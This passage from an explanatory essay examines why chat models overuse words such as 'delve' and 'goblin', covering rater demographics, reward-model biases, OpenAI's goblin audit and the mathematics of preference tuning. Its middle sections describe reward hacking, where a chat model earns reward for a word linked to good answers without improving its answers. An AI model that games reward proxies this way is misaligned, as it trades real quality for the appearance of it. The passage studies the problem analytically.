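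Some African workers may also have continued under other names. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a seller with a Kenyan phone number offering verified accounts on Outlier, a sister platform of Remotasks. The accounts were registered in the US, Canada and the Philippines. Okeke (2026), in *Nigeria's AI Training Workers Are Being Locked Out*, reports a similar trade in several African countries and says Outlier's app rejects Nigerian phone numbers. A company that checks only where an account is registered would not know how many of its raters are in Nigeria.

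Even if all the Nigerians left in March 2024, the Kenyans and Pakistanis left then too, and Meta changed other parts of the training between the two generations. Chooi says the example answers for SFT may have differed. The preference tuning changed from RLHF for Llama 2 to DPO for the Llama 3 models. The two models Chooi tested also differ in size, at 13 billion and 8 billion parameters. Any of these changes could cause a difference between them.

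### Counting "delve"

Chooi also counted the bigrams containing "delve" in each collection, including forms such as "delves".

| Text | Bigrams with "delve" | All bigrams | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian English | 5 | 400,782 | 12.5 |
| American English | 22 | 7,004,385 | 3.1 |
| Llama 2 base | 1 | 256,597 | 3.9 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 7 | 223,695 | 31.3 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 2 | 243,634 | 8.2 |
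| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 12 | 243,718 | 49.2 |

The Nigerian rate is four times the American one, which is consistent with Hern's claim, but the comparison rests on few uses of "delve". A word in the middle of a sentence belongs to two bigrams, one with the word before it and one with the word after, so the five Nigerian bigrams probably represent about three uses and the 22 American ones about 11. If Nigerians and Americans used the word equally often, three or more of those 14 uses would fall in the smaller Nigerian corpus about 4% of the time. With one fewer Nigerian use, the figure would be 15%. Both calculations assume that the uses are independent, but one writer could have supplied all three Nigerian uses.

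The model counts are no more reliable. "Delve" became eight times as common between Llama 2's base and chat versions and six times as common between Llama 3.1's. The larger increase in Llama 2 might suggest that Nigerian raters added to the earlier model's use of the word, but one more bigram from the Llama 2 base model would have cut that increase to fourfold, below Llama 3.1's. Chooi therefore draws no conclusion about "delve".

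Taken at face value, the final counts fit the hypothesis poorly. Llama 3.1 Instruct used "delve" more than Llama 2 Chat (12 against seven), although the Nigerian raters had probably gone. That difference could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't prove that the raters were irrelevant. But a larger count is also evidence against the hypothesis. In Juzek and Ward's comparison, the use of "underscore" rose steeply after the base stage in Llama 3.2, which Meta released in September 2024, six months after the closure. Either Nigerians still contributed to the training, directly or through older data, or a model can acquire the habit without them.

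Regional English could be at most a starting point for ChatGPT-3.5's use of "delve" in abstracts, which some later process multiplied. The model used the word's four forms 218 times per million words in its abstracts. If Nigerians had written every one of its example answers and used the word at most 12.5 times per million, as in Chooi's corpus, a model that copied them faithfully would reach about a seventeenth of that rate. However, the word may be more common in abstracts than in other writing, and the gap is much smaller for Llama 2 Chat, which answered everyday requests and used the word at about two and a half times the Nigerian rate.

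### Region, age or the task itself

The experiment in which raters chose the abstract with more of the suspect words 52.4% of the time does not help to separate these possibilities, because most of the participants were African and none came from Britain or the US. People in general may share the small preference it found. Juzek and Ward's earlier experiment, with participants in India, can't serve as the comparison because it used different abstracts.

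Juzek and Ward list several explanations that they cannot tell apart: where raters live, which dialect they speak, how old they are, and the rating task itself. Age has received too little attention. Raters tend to be young, and three-quarters of OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors were under 35. Since most of the focal words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, Juzek and Ward suggest that young raters may have passed on and sped up an ordinary generational change in word use. This could happen wherever the raters lived.

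Researchers could test the regional explanation. Chooi proposes repeating the bigram comparison with Kenyan and Philippine English, because Remotasks closed in Kenya but not in the Philippines. If raters' English matters, Llama should show a shift for Kenyan English like the one for Nigerian English, and none for Philippine English. A cleaner but far more expensive test would give identical models the same SFT, then tune each on the judgements of raters from a different country. A cheaper first test would show Juzek and Ward's 30 pairs of abstracts to Nigerian, Philippine and American raters of the same age and compare their choices.

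## Do reward models favour particular words?

In RLHF, raters' judgements affect the chat model only through a reward model's scores. If the reward model scores "underscore" more favourably than the raters did, the chat model can learn to overuse the word even though the raters barely cared about it.

### How choices become scores

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, which they alter so that it takes a request and an answer and outputs a single number. They then typically fit it with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The formula converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

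P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

The formula can also convert a preference rate into a score difference. If raters choose the answer with some feature in a share p of otherwise equal pairs, that feature should raise an answer's score by ln(p / (1 − p)). The 52.4% preference in Juzek and Ward's second experiment corresponds to about 0.1 points for all the vocabulary differences between two abstracts combined.

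A reward model can wrongly give credit for a feature that tends to accompany quality. Suppose raters with medical training always choose the more accurate of two answers and ignore vocabulary. Accurate answers happen to contain "underscore" more often, so answers with the word win 60% of their comparisons with answers that lack it. A reward model that could judge medical accuracy would reward accuracy and not the word, but one that couldn't would best predict the raters' choices by scoring answers with "underscore" 0.41 points higher.

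The raters' judgements don't correct this mistake, because the word and accuracy go together in the answers they judged. The chat model's own answers can contain "underscore" without being accurate, and they still earn the extra 0.41 points. Training therefore makes the word more common without making the answers any better, which researchers call reward hacking.

DPO uses the same formula, with the chat model itself as the scorer. An answer's score depends on how much more probable the answer has become since DPO training began. A word that merely tends to appear in good answers can therefore gain undeserved credit in DPO too.

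*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists length, bold type and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", among the surface features that reward models can favour. Individual words are harder to study because there are many of them and each appears in few answers.

### Jargon in matched pairs

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) came closest to a controlled test of vocabulary when they tested jargon in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They built pairs of answers that differ mainly in one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness.

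To test for jargon, they took 100 questions that people had asked chat models and had GPT-4o answer them. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer with specialised terms, and rewrote that version in simple language. The researchers compared the two rewrites and left out the original answer. Rewriting by GPT-4o may introduce unintended changes, and this design exposes both versions to them.

Four open reward models scored each pair, and three people in the US or UK chose the version they preferred. The majority preferred the version with jargon in 20.9% of pairs. The reward models scored that version higher in 47.5% of pairs on average, and they disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. At these rates, the two would disagree in about 49% of pairs even if the scores were unrelated to people's preferences, so the scores did not help predict which version people would prefer.

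But 47.5% is still slightly less than half, so training on these scores would not push a chat model towards jargon on average, although the paper's title might suggest that it would. It would only fail to push the model away from jargon, whereas training on the participants' judgements would have done so.

The difference may come from the reward models' training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the labelled comparisons behind all four models. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, raters preferred that answer 54.4% of the time, even though people shown jargon on its own mostly rejected it. We would expect this pattern if jargon often accompanies something that raters value, such as expertise.

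Differences between the two groups of raters may also have contributed. Participants in the experiment had to justify every choice in writing, so they were probably more careful than the hurried raters in Juzek and Ward's hypothesis. The two versions were also extremely different, since the instructions asked for advanced jargon in one and language a non-expert could easily understand in the other.

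Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on 1,000 examples, including 750 pairs in which GPT-4o had added jargon to the rejected answer. The share of pairs in which the version with jargon scored higher fell by about 26 percentage points, to roughly the share in which people preferred it, while results on a standard test of reward models barely changed. A few hundred comparisons can evidently change how a reward model scores a kind of vocabulary, and the change does not show in its general accuracy.

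Jargon is an imperfect proxy for signature words. In one of the paper's examples, the plain version mentions healthy blood pressure and the jargon version mentions "hemodynamic homeostasis". Signature words such as "underscore" and "intricate" are formal, but any educated reader knows them.

The pairs for vagueness come closer to the usual chat-model vocabulary. In one, the vague answer calls a research topic "multifaceted" and promises a broad exploration of it, while the other answer describes particular methods. The human judges, who were the researchers themselves, preferred the specific answer, but the reward model scored the vague one higher. Across all these pairs, the reward models scored the vague answer higher about 61% of the time. But the two answers differ in content as well as wording, so the vocabulary may not have affected the scores.

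These percentages also don't measure how much higher the preferred text scores. A reward model that had learned Juzek and Ward's 52.4% preference perfectly would give the abstract with more suspect words an extra 0.1 points. If the two abstracts were otherwise equal, that abstract would score higher in 100% of pairs. A reward model can therefore prefer a feature almost every time and still give it little weight. For a chat model in training, the weight matters more than how often the feature wins, because a small bonus for a word can be outweighed by much larger differences in accuracy, relevance and length.

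### Newer reward models

Developers have known about some of these problems for years and have tried to remove them. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them among the best available, and found that many biases remained.

Their test of length used school mathematics problems, each with a correct answer of about 170 words, a correct answer of about 480 words and an incorrect answer of about 180 words. The oldest reward model picked the correct answer over the incorrect one more often when the correct answer was long. The developers of several newer models chose training data to remove a preference for length but overcorrected, and those models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one.

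In another test, Fein and colleagues put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer without changing the answer itself. When they did this to correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Even when both answers were wrong, all five models tended to score the more confident one higher. A short stock phrase can therefore shift a score a good deal. But this phrase also adds the information that the answer may be wrong, while replacing "highlight" with "underscore" barely changes the meaning.

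The most relevant result concerns the writing styles of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how well an answer fits the style of a model m by comparing how predictable the answer is for m and for a panel of other models:

style fit = predictability for m − median predictability for the other models

Predictability here is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Subtracting the panel's median gives a value that is high if model m predicts the text unusually well compared with the rest of the panel. The subtraction matters because some text is easy for every model to predict.

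They calculated this for 4,800 answers and ten language models and correlated it with the scores from each reward model. Ignoring sign, the correlations averaged only about 0.1. For some language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, which corresponds to 4% to 16% of the variation in how the answers ranked.

A model's signature words help make its text recognisable, so a reward model that favours one model's style may be favouring its vocabulary. Fein and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity to style could come from preference data, which contains many answers by well-known models. A less troubling possibility is that one language model writes better answers than the others. Text that resembles its output would then tend to be better too, and even a fair reward model would score it higher. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that style and content are entangled in these scores.

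### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Most tests begin with a feature that researchers already suspect. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, instead had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 256,000 tokens for the reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3.

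The table shows the five highest-scoring words for two of the reward models, counting variants such as "Love" and "LOVE" once. The scores can be compared only within a column, because each model has its own scale.

| Gemma-based model | Score | Llama-based model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| love | 4.56 | freedom | 3.36 |
| felicity | 4.47 | love | 3.25 |
| sonder | 4.22 | life | 3.20 |
| wonder | 4.19 | connection | 2.97 |
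| hope | 4.16 | imagination | 2.84 |

The Gemma-based model scores "felicity" 0.31 points higher than "hope". Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this means about 58% of raters should prefer "felicity" to "hope" as the greatest thing ever, which is hard to believe. "Sonder" is even stranger, because few raters can ever have judged an answer that contained it. The writer John Koenig coined the word in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own.

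"Sonder" also scored well as an answer to "What, in one word, is the worst thing ever?" A word that scores well as both the best and the worst thing somewhat resembles a signature word, because its score cannot depend much on whether it fits the question. Christian and colleagues found only a few such words, and some were evasive answers such as "depends", which do fit both questions.

Most of the reward models gave higher scores to words that are more frequent in English, so "felicity" and "sonder" do not reflect a general preference for rare and elegant words. Part of the reason is that pleasant words tend to be common, but the effect did not disappear when the researchers controlled for each word's emotional tone. For the question about the greatest thing, it remained statistically significant in five of the ten models.

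This counts against a simple version of the reward-model explanation. The focal words are rare in ordinary English, so a general bonus for frequency would favour "show" over "underscore" and "look" over "delve". If reward models do favour the focal words, they probably favour them individually or because they tend to appear in a style that scores well. One-word answers can't test the second possibility, because a single word is too little text to show a style.

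### Preferences inherited from the base model

The same developer made both reward models in the table and trained them on the same preference data, yet one ranked "love" first and the other "freedom". Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced this difference to the pretrained language models they were built on.

The researchers used a dictionary from psychology that sorts words into two groups. "Agency" words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern individual goals, and "communion" words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships. They tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the questions about the best and worst things. On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included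 five communion words and no agency words for Gemma, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama.

The language models themselves showed the same split. Llama 3.2 3B favoured agency and Gemma 2 2B favoured communion in the probabilities they assigned to each word as an answer. This was true of both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions that had only been pretrained.

To check that the dictionary had not determined the result, the researchers also compared the two instruction-tuned models on every token they share, about 85,500 in all:

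difference = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

p is the probability that Gemma gives a token, and q is the probability that Llama gives it. The second bracket measures how far the models disagree, and the first reduces the weight of tokens that both models give very low probability. For the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" had the highest value of any token, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" had a higher value than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of different sizes.

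Finally, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings, and checked the scores every 1,000 steps. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed, and then stayed roughly constant for the last two-thirds of training. In a separate set of runs, it took around 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the difference. Even then, a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen still scored differently from the Llama-based one.

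### Why this blurs the line between pretraining and preference

The results on inheritance show that a word can appear at a human rate in the base model and become common during preference tuning without any rater having favoured it. The reward model also began as a language model, so a preference from pretraining can affect its scores and make the word more common during tuning. In that case, comparing checkpoints would correctly show when the word became common, but we would wrongly attribute the change to the raters' judgements.

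Inheritance also means that pretraining could contribute to overuse beyond the ceiling that ruled out the register account, because rewards, unlike imitation, have no such limit. Suppose a language model has learned from pretraining that "intricate" tends to appear in sophisticated academic prose, and a developer turns it into a reward model. If the reward model then scores text higher for containing the word, training can push the chat model's use of it beyond the rate in any human text. Pretraining would explain why that word was favoured, while the amount of overuse would depend on how strongly the developer optimised for the scores during preference tuning.

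Nobody has yet shown that this happens with signature words. "Love" and "freedom" are different answers to a question about values, so a preference between them may not carry over to near-synonyms such as "highlight" and "underscore". Christian and colleagues also started their reward models from instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma, so some of what the reward models inherited may have come from the raters and example answers that Meta and Google had used. Those cannot account for all of it, because the split also appears in the pretrained versions.

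Researchers could test this directly with open reward models by replacing "highlight" with "underscore" in medical abstracts, wherever both fit, and measuring how much the score changes. They could then repeat the test with reward models trained from different base models on the same judgements. If the swap raised the score by about the same amount in every model, the judgements would be the likely source of the preference. If the increase depended on the base model, pretraining would be the likely source.

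### OpenAI's goblin investigation

Outsiders can't inspect the rewards used to train commercial chat models. The best evidence comes from OpenAI, which traced one of its models' verbal habits to a particular reward signal and published the results in April 2026.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few of the model's metaphors and asked for the check to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

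With GPT-5.4, the creatures became much more noticeable. They were especially common among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Its instructions told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

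The instructions could explain part of this, since a model told to be playful will produce more playful metaphors. But mentions of the creatures had been increasing from one version to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them. Its staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers that models had written during reinforcement learning. They set answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins against answers to the same task that did not.

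The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures in 76.2% of the datasets, a percentage that requires at least 21 datasets. If each dataset had been equally likely to lean either way, a result this lopsided would occur only about 1% of the time with 21 datasets, and less often with more. The audit covered several reward signals, so one was more likely to stand out by chance, but the figures on ChatGPT users had also pointed to this one.

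OpenAI did not use matched pairs like those in the jargon study. Answers that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the signal may have rewarded the playfulness instead of the word. This makes little difference to the overuse, because if playful answers score higher and often mention goblins, training will make goblins more common either way.

### How the goblins spread

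The Nerdy signal explained why the model often mentioned creatures in the Nerdy personality, but it was also mentioning them outside that personality. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the model mentioned them during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, even though the reward applied only when the instructions were present.

The habit could spread to all of ChatGPT and still be concentrated in one personality, because rates that rise by a similar proportion can remain far apart. If a model mentions goblins in 100 of every 10,000 Nerdy answers and one of every 10,000 others, doubling both rates gives 200 and two.

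OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The word becomes more common in the answers that the model writes during training.
4. Some of those answers become examples for SFT.
5. The model trained on the examples uses the word even more readily.

The first three steps describe ordinary reinforcement learning, and the audit and training curves support them well. The last two explain how the habit passes to later models. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The search also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

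GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. This fits the explanation that the SFT data passed on the habit, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward signal may also have been part of its training. OpenAI has not published a comparison that would separate the two influences. Training on machine-written text can also spread signature words in other ways.

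OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned the creatures less often. The company also removed the reward signal from training and filtered out training data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. OpenAI employees immediately noticed the new model's mentions of goblins in Codex, so the company added an instruction there forbidding talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the instruction was visible in files OpenAI had published with the open-source version of Codex. OpenAI later published a command that lets users remove the instruction if they want the creatures back.

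### From "goblin" to "delve"

The goblin case is good evidence that one reward signal can create a verbal habit that spreads well beyond the setting where the reward applies. OpenAI did not run the strictest test, which would be to train the same model with and without the signal. But the concentration in one personality, the higher scores for creature words and the parallel rise during training are all evidence that the signal was the cause, and no rival explanation accounts for all three. If the habit had come from an internet fashion, for example, it should have been spread more evenly across ChatGPT.

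It is unclear whether human raters played any part in this case, because OpenAI has not said how it produced the Nerdy scores. They could have come from a reward model fitted to people's choices, or from a language model that judged how well each answer matched a description of the personality. In the second case, it is possible that no person ever preferred an answer because it mentioned a goblin. Even if people did supply the judgements, the scores may have exaggerated their preferences, as in the example of the medical answers.

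It also doesn't explain why the model began mentioning goblins. A reward can only increase what a model already writes occasionally, and OpenAI says the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1. Something earlier in training, which could have been pretraining, SFT or another reward, must have made goblins more likely in a playful metaphor than other creatures such as dragons or badgers.

The case also does not show that "delve" arose in the same way. ChatGPT-3.5 was overusing "delves" years before OpenAI tuned a Nerdy personality, and the company has published no audit of the rewards used to train that model. The two words also belong to nearly opposite styles. A reward for whimsy could not have produced "delve", "underscore" and "intricate", though one for formality or apparent expertise might have.

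The goblins also appeared in only one company's models, so a mistake in one reward signal is enough to explain them. But models from Meta and OpenAI overuse many of the same words, including "underscore", and separate mistakes at different companies would be unlikely to produce that overlap. The companies would need something in common, such as similar preferences among their raters, similar biases in their reward models, or training data that came from one another's models.

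A developer that still has its old reward models and training records could help to settle whether those models favoured "delve" by comparing the scores of answers with and without the word, as OpenAI did for "goblin".

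## How can a slight preference become a fixed habit?

Rewards can make a model use a word more often than any human text does, but the measured preferences for signature words are small. Juzek and Ward's participants chose the abstract with more suspect words only 52.4% of the time, while ChatGPT-3.5 used "delves" hundreds of times as often as medical authors had. Juzek and Ward suggest that minor preferences become entrenched when developers train on them at scale. The mathematics of preference tuning shows how this could happen and how much it could explain.

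### What the training aims for

In RLHF, training tries to raise the average reward of the chat model's answers, while the KL penalty holds the model near its starting point. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model writes text y, p(y) the new model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training then tries to maximise

J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log[p(y) / p₀(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero if the model has not changed and grows as it moves away. The model that maximises J has the probabilities

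p\*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability of a text is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) outlines a short proof. Rearranging the definition of p\* gives r(y) = β log[p\*(y) / p₀(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this into J(p) leaves

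J(p) = β log Z − β Σ p(y) log[p(y) / p\*(y)]

Z does not depend on p. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between p and p\*, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two are identical. J is therefore highest when p equals p\*.

Nobody can calculate Z in practice, because it covers every possible text, but it cancels out when we compare two texts. If text A scores d points more than text B, then

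p\*(A) / p\*(B) = [p₀(A) / p₀(B)] × exp(d / β)

Training multiplies the starting odds by exp(d/β). GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this turns a linear difference in reward into an exponential difference in probability.

### What a 52.4% preference could become

The 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.096 points. The table shows how this gap changes the odds between two texts at different values of β. The last two columns give the favoured text's new share of the pair's combined probability if it started at 50% or 1%.

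| β | Odds multiplied by | From 50% | From 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 52.4% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 72% | 2.6% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 87% | 6.5% |
| 0.03 | 25 | 96% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 15,000 | 99.99% | 99.3% |

"Underscore" was 29 times as common in the instruct version of Llama as in the base version. A gap of 0.096 would multiply the odds by 29 at a β of about 0.0285. Meta used DPO for Llama 3, but DPO has the same target.

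This calculation is only an illustration, because the preference was for whole abstracts, not single words. If the gap were split equally among ten words, each would account for 0.0096 points, and a β of 0.03 would multiply each word's odds by only 1.4. We could also match almost any increase by choosing a suitable β, so the match with "underscore" is not evidence that the process happened.

The exponential also magnifies the experiment's uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to about 56%. At a β of 0.03, the low end would cut the odds to about a quarter of their starting value, and the high end would multiply them by about 3,100.

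We can't choose β from published values unless we also know the scale of the rewards. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) notes that dividing the rewards by β gives an equivalent training objective, so dividing β by ten has the same effect as multiplying every reward by ten.

GX-Chen and colleagues describe a β of 0.001 as common. At that value, a gap of 0.1 points would multiply the odds by e¹⁰⁰, a number with 44 digits. The final reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 has no KL penalty, according to Karouzos and colleagues.

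If training reached its target under these settings, a chat model would almost never use the lower-scoring of two synonyms. Real models still vary their wording, so training must fall well short of that target. Developers can stop it early, and a network can't change the probability of one text without affecting others. The formula treats each request separately, but OpenAI's reward for the Nerdy personality also made mentions of goblins more common in other answers.

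### Does the KL penalty cause collapse or prevent it?

Mode collapse occurs when a model keeps producing the same few outputs although many others would be acceptable. Researchers give seemingly conflicting accounts of how the KL penalty affects it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents collapse, while GX-Chen and colleagues argue that training with the penalty is designed to produce collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to reward maximisation and says the penalty counteracts it. Xiao and colleagues argue that the penalty itself biases the trained model towards the starting model's preferences.

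These claims are compatible because they concern different parts of the same formula. The proof that the penalty prevents collapse shows that every text the starting model could write keeps a probability above zero. A probability of one in 10⁴³ meets that condition, but nobody would ever see a text that rare. The other papers are about whether the alternatives remain common enough to appear.

Xiao and colleagues illustrate the pressure from rewards with two answers, the first of which raters prefer 51% to 49%. Without a penalty, a model maximizes its reward by giving the first answer every time. With a penalty weight (β) of 1 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the tuned model would give the first answer exactly 51% of the time.

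The penalty skews the result when the starting model already produces one answer much more often than another. Suppose it writes answer A 90% of the time and answer B the other 10%, but 60% of raters prefer B. At a β of 1, the new odds in favour of A are 9 × (40/60), or 6 to 1. The tuned model still writes A about 86% of the time, even though the reward model captures the raters' preferences perfectly. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case "preference collapse", in which the starting model is so one-sided that the minority's preference practically disappears.

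They looked for this one-sidedness in two open models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For each prompt, they generated two answers and calculated each answer's share of the pair's combined probability. The starting models' shares were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the shares implied by the reward model were spread more evenly.

Xiao and colleagues then replaced the KL penalty with one that encourages the model to spread its probability over plausible answers. They measured how far the tuned models' preferences were from the reward model's, where zero means a perfect match. The new penalty cut the mismatch from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT. This supports the claim that the usual penalty distorts preferences, although more than half the mismatch remained.

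The result may not carry over to synonyms. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the starting models' extreme shares come from differences in length, because a text's probability shrinks with each additional token. Two abstracts that differ only in whether they use "highlight" or "underscore" are almost the same length, so the starting odds between them should be far less lopsided.

GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula in small artificial problems where they could see every probability. In one, two good answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, but the starting model was about 6.7 times as likely to give the lower-scoring one. The formula predicts that the better answer should become the more likely one once β falls below 0.132. In the experiment, this happened between 0.15 and 0.10. When two answers had equal rewards, training never made the rarer one more likely than the other.

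The same calculation shows how strong a preference must be for a rare word to catch up with a common one. If a model starts out writing "highlight" 50 times as often as "underscore" in some context, the two become equally likely when the extra reward for "underscore" reaches β × ln 50. At a β of 0.1, raters would have to prefer "underscore" about 60% of the time. At 0.03, 53% would be enough, and at 0.01, 51%. A slight preference can therefore make a rare word the usual choice, as well as more frequent, but only if raters prefer that word or something that comes with it.

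### Typicality bias

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that raters also prefer text because it is predictable, a tendency it calls typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Raters may therefore choose the more conventional of two equally good answers.

They use the probability that a base model assigns to a text as a measure of how typical it is, and add this to the reward:

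r(y) = r_true(y) + α log p₀(y)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, and α is the strength of the bias. (The full version has a noise term that is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out.) Putting this reward into the formula for p\* gives

p\*(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y) / β)

Among equally good texts, the new probabilities are the old ones raised to the power 1 + α/β and rescaled to add up to 1. Any power above 1 shifts probability toward the texts that were already more likely.

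Suppose a model picks one of two equally good synonyms 60% of the time and the other 40%, and α is four times β, so the power is 5. 0.6⁵ is 0.0778 and 0.4⁵ is 0.0102. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives new shares of 88% and 12%. The table shows how other starting shares change in a choice between two words.

| Starting share | Power 2 | Power 5 | Power 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 55% | 60% |
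| 60% | 69% | 88% | 98% |
| 80% | 94% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.002% | under 0.0001% |

A habit could form this way even if no rater favoured a particular word. Raters would only need to like expected wording in general, and each word's starting share would determine whether the model came to use it more or less often.

### How strong is the bias?

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and the same correctness rating. The answer that was more probable under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07.

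Zhang and colleagues' α of 0.57 can't be put directly into the formula, because they fitted it to the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole text. Using it anyway, with a β of 0.1, would give a power of 6.7 and turn a 60/40 choice between two words into 94/6. In a 200-token answer, choosing the 60% word over the 40% word raises the total log probability by ln 1.5, or about 0.41, but raises the average by only 0.002.

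At the fitted α, that choice earns about 0.0012 points. With a β of 0.1, it changes 60/40 to about 60.3/39.7, too small a change to notice. Reaching a power of 5 would require a β of about 0.0007 for answers of this length. That is close to the 0.001 that GX-Chen and colleagues call common, so the mechanism may still matter when the penalty is very weak. The HelpSteer estimate does not show that the mechanism causes strong sharpening when the penalty is moderate.

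Typicality is also hard to separate from quality. Answers with equal correctness ratings can still differ in clarity, organisation or relevance, and a clear answer may also be more predictable. In that case raters would be rewarding clarity, and the estimate of α would be too high.

Zhang and colleagues also sampled 2,500 comparisons from each of four preference datasets. Five base models assigned a higher probability to the preferred answer more often than chance, by 4 to 12 percentage points. The researchers did not match these answers for correctness, and in one dataset GPT-4 made the judgements instead of people. The pattern is consistent with typicality bias, but it could also arise because the preferred answers were better.

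### Why typicality cannot pick out a rare word

Typicality bias strengthens whichever wording is already most likely, so by itself it should push "delves" out of medical abstracts. Suppose a model writes "explores" 95% of the time and "delves into" 5% of the time. Raising both probabilities to the power of 5 and rescaling them to sum to 1 reduces "delves into" to about one choice in 2.5 million.

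Typicality bias also means that any other preference for a rarer text must be stronger to make it as likely as the more common one. The two become equally likely only when the extra reward from that preference reaches (α + β) × ln(p₀ of the more common text / p₀ of the rarer one). In the same 95/5 choice, with a β of 0.1 and no typicality bias, "delves into" would become equally likely if raters preferred it 57% of the time. With an α of 0.4, which gives the power of 5, they would have to prefer it 81% of the time, typicality aside.

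However, a word can be rare overall and still be the most likely choice in its context. Names are the clearest case, because a story can use any of hundreds and none has a large share. Suppose a model picks one name for 2% of its heroes and each of 98 others for 1%. Raising these probabilities to the power of 5 and rescaling them to total 100% increases the leading name's share from 2% to 25%, and a power of 10 increases it to 91%. This could help explain the overuse of a name like "Elias", if it already had a small lead.

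Even here, no name can take more than 100% of the choices. Assuming stories name their characters as often as before, "Elias" could become 900 times as common only if it was already the most common name but made up at most one in 900 choices. Nobody has reported measuring this in a base model.

Comparisons of base and tuned models give mixed evidence for sharpening. In Parikh's one-word tasks, the base models already ranked the answer that became the favourite after tuning first among a handful of popular answers in more than half of the categories, as sharpening would predict. But Llama's base version used "underscore" less than people do, and tuning made it far more common. Across six model families, the base models already overused "suggest", and the instruct versions did not use it more. Sharpening should have increased its use if it was already the most likely word where it appeared.

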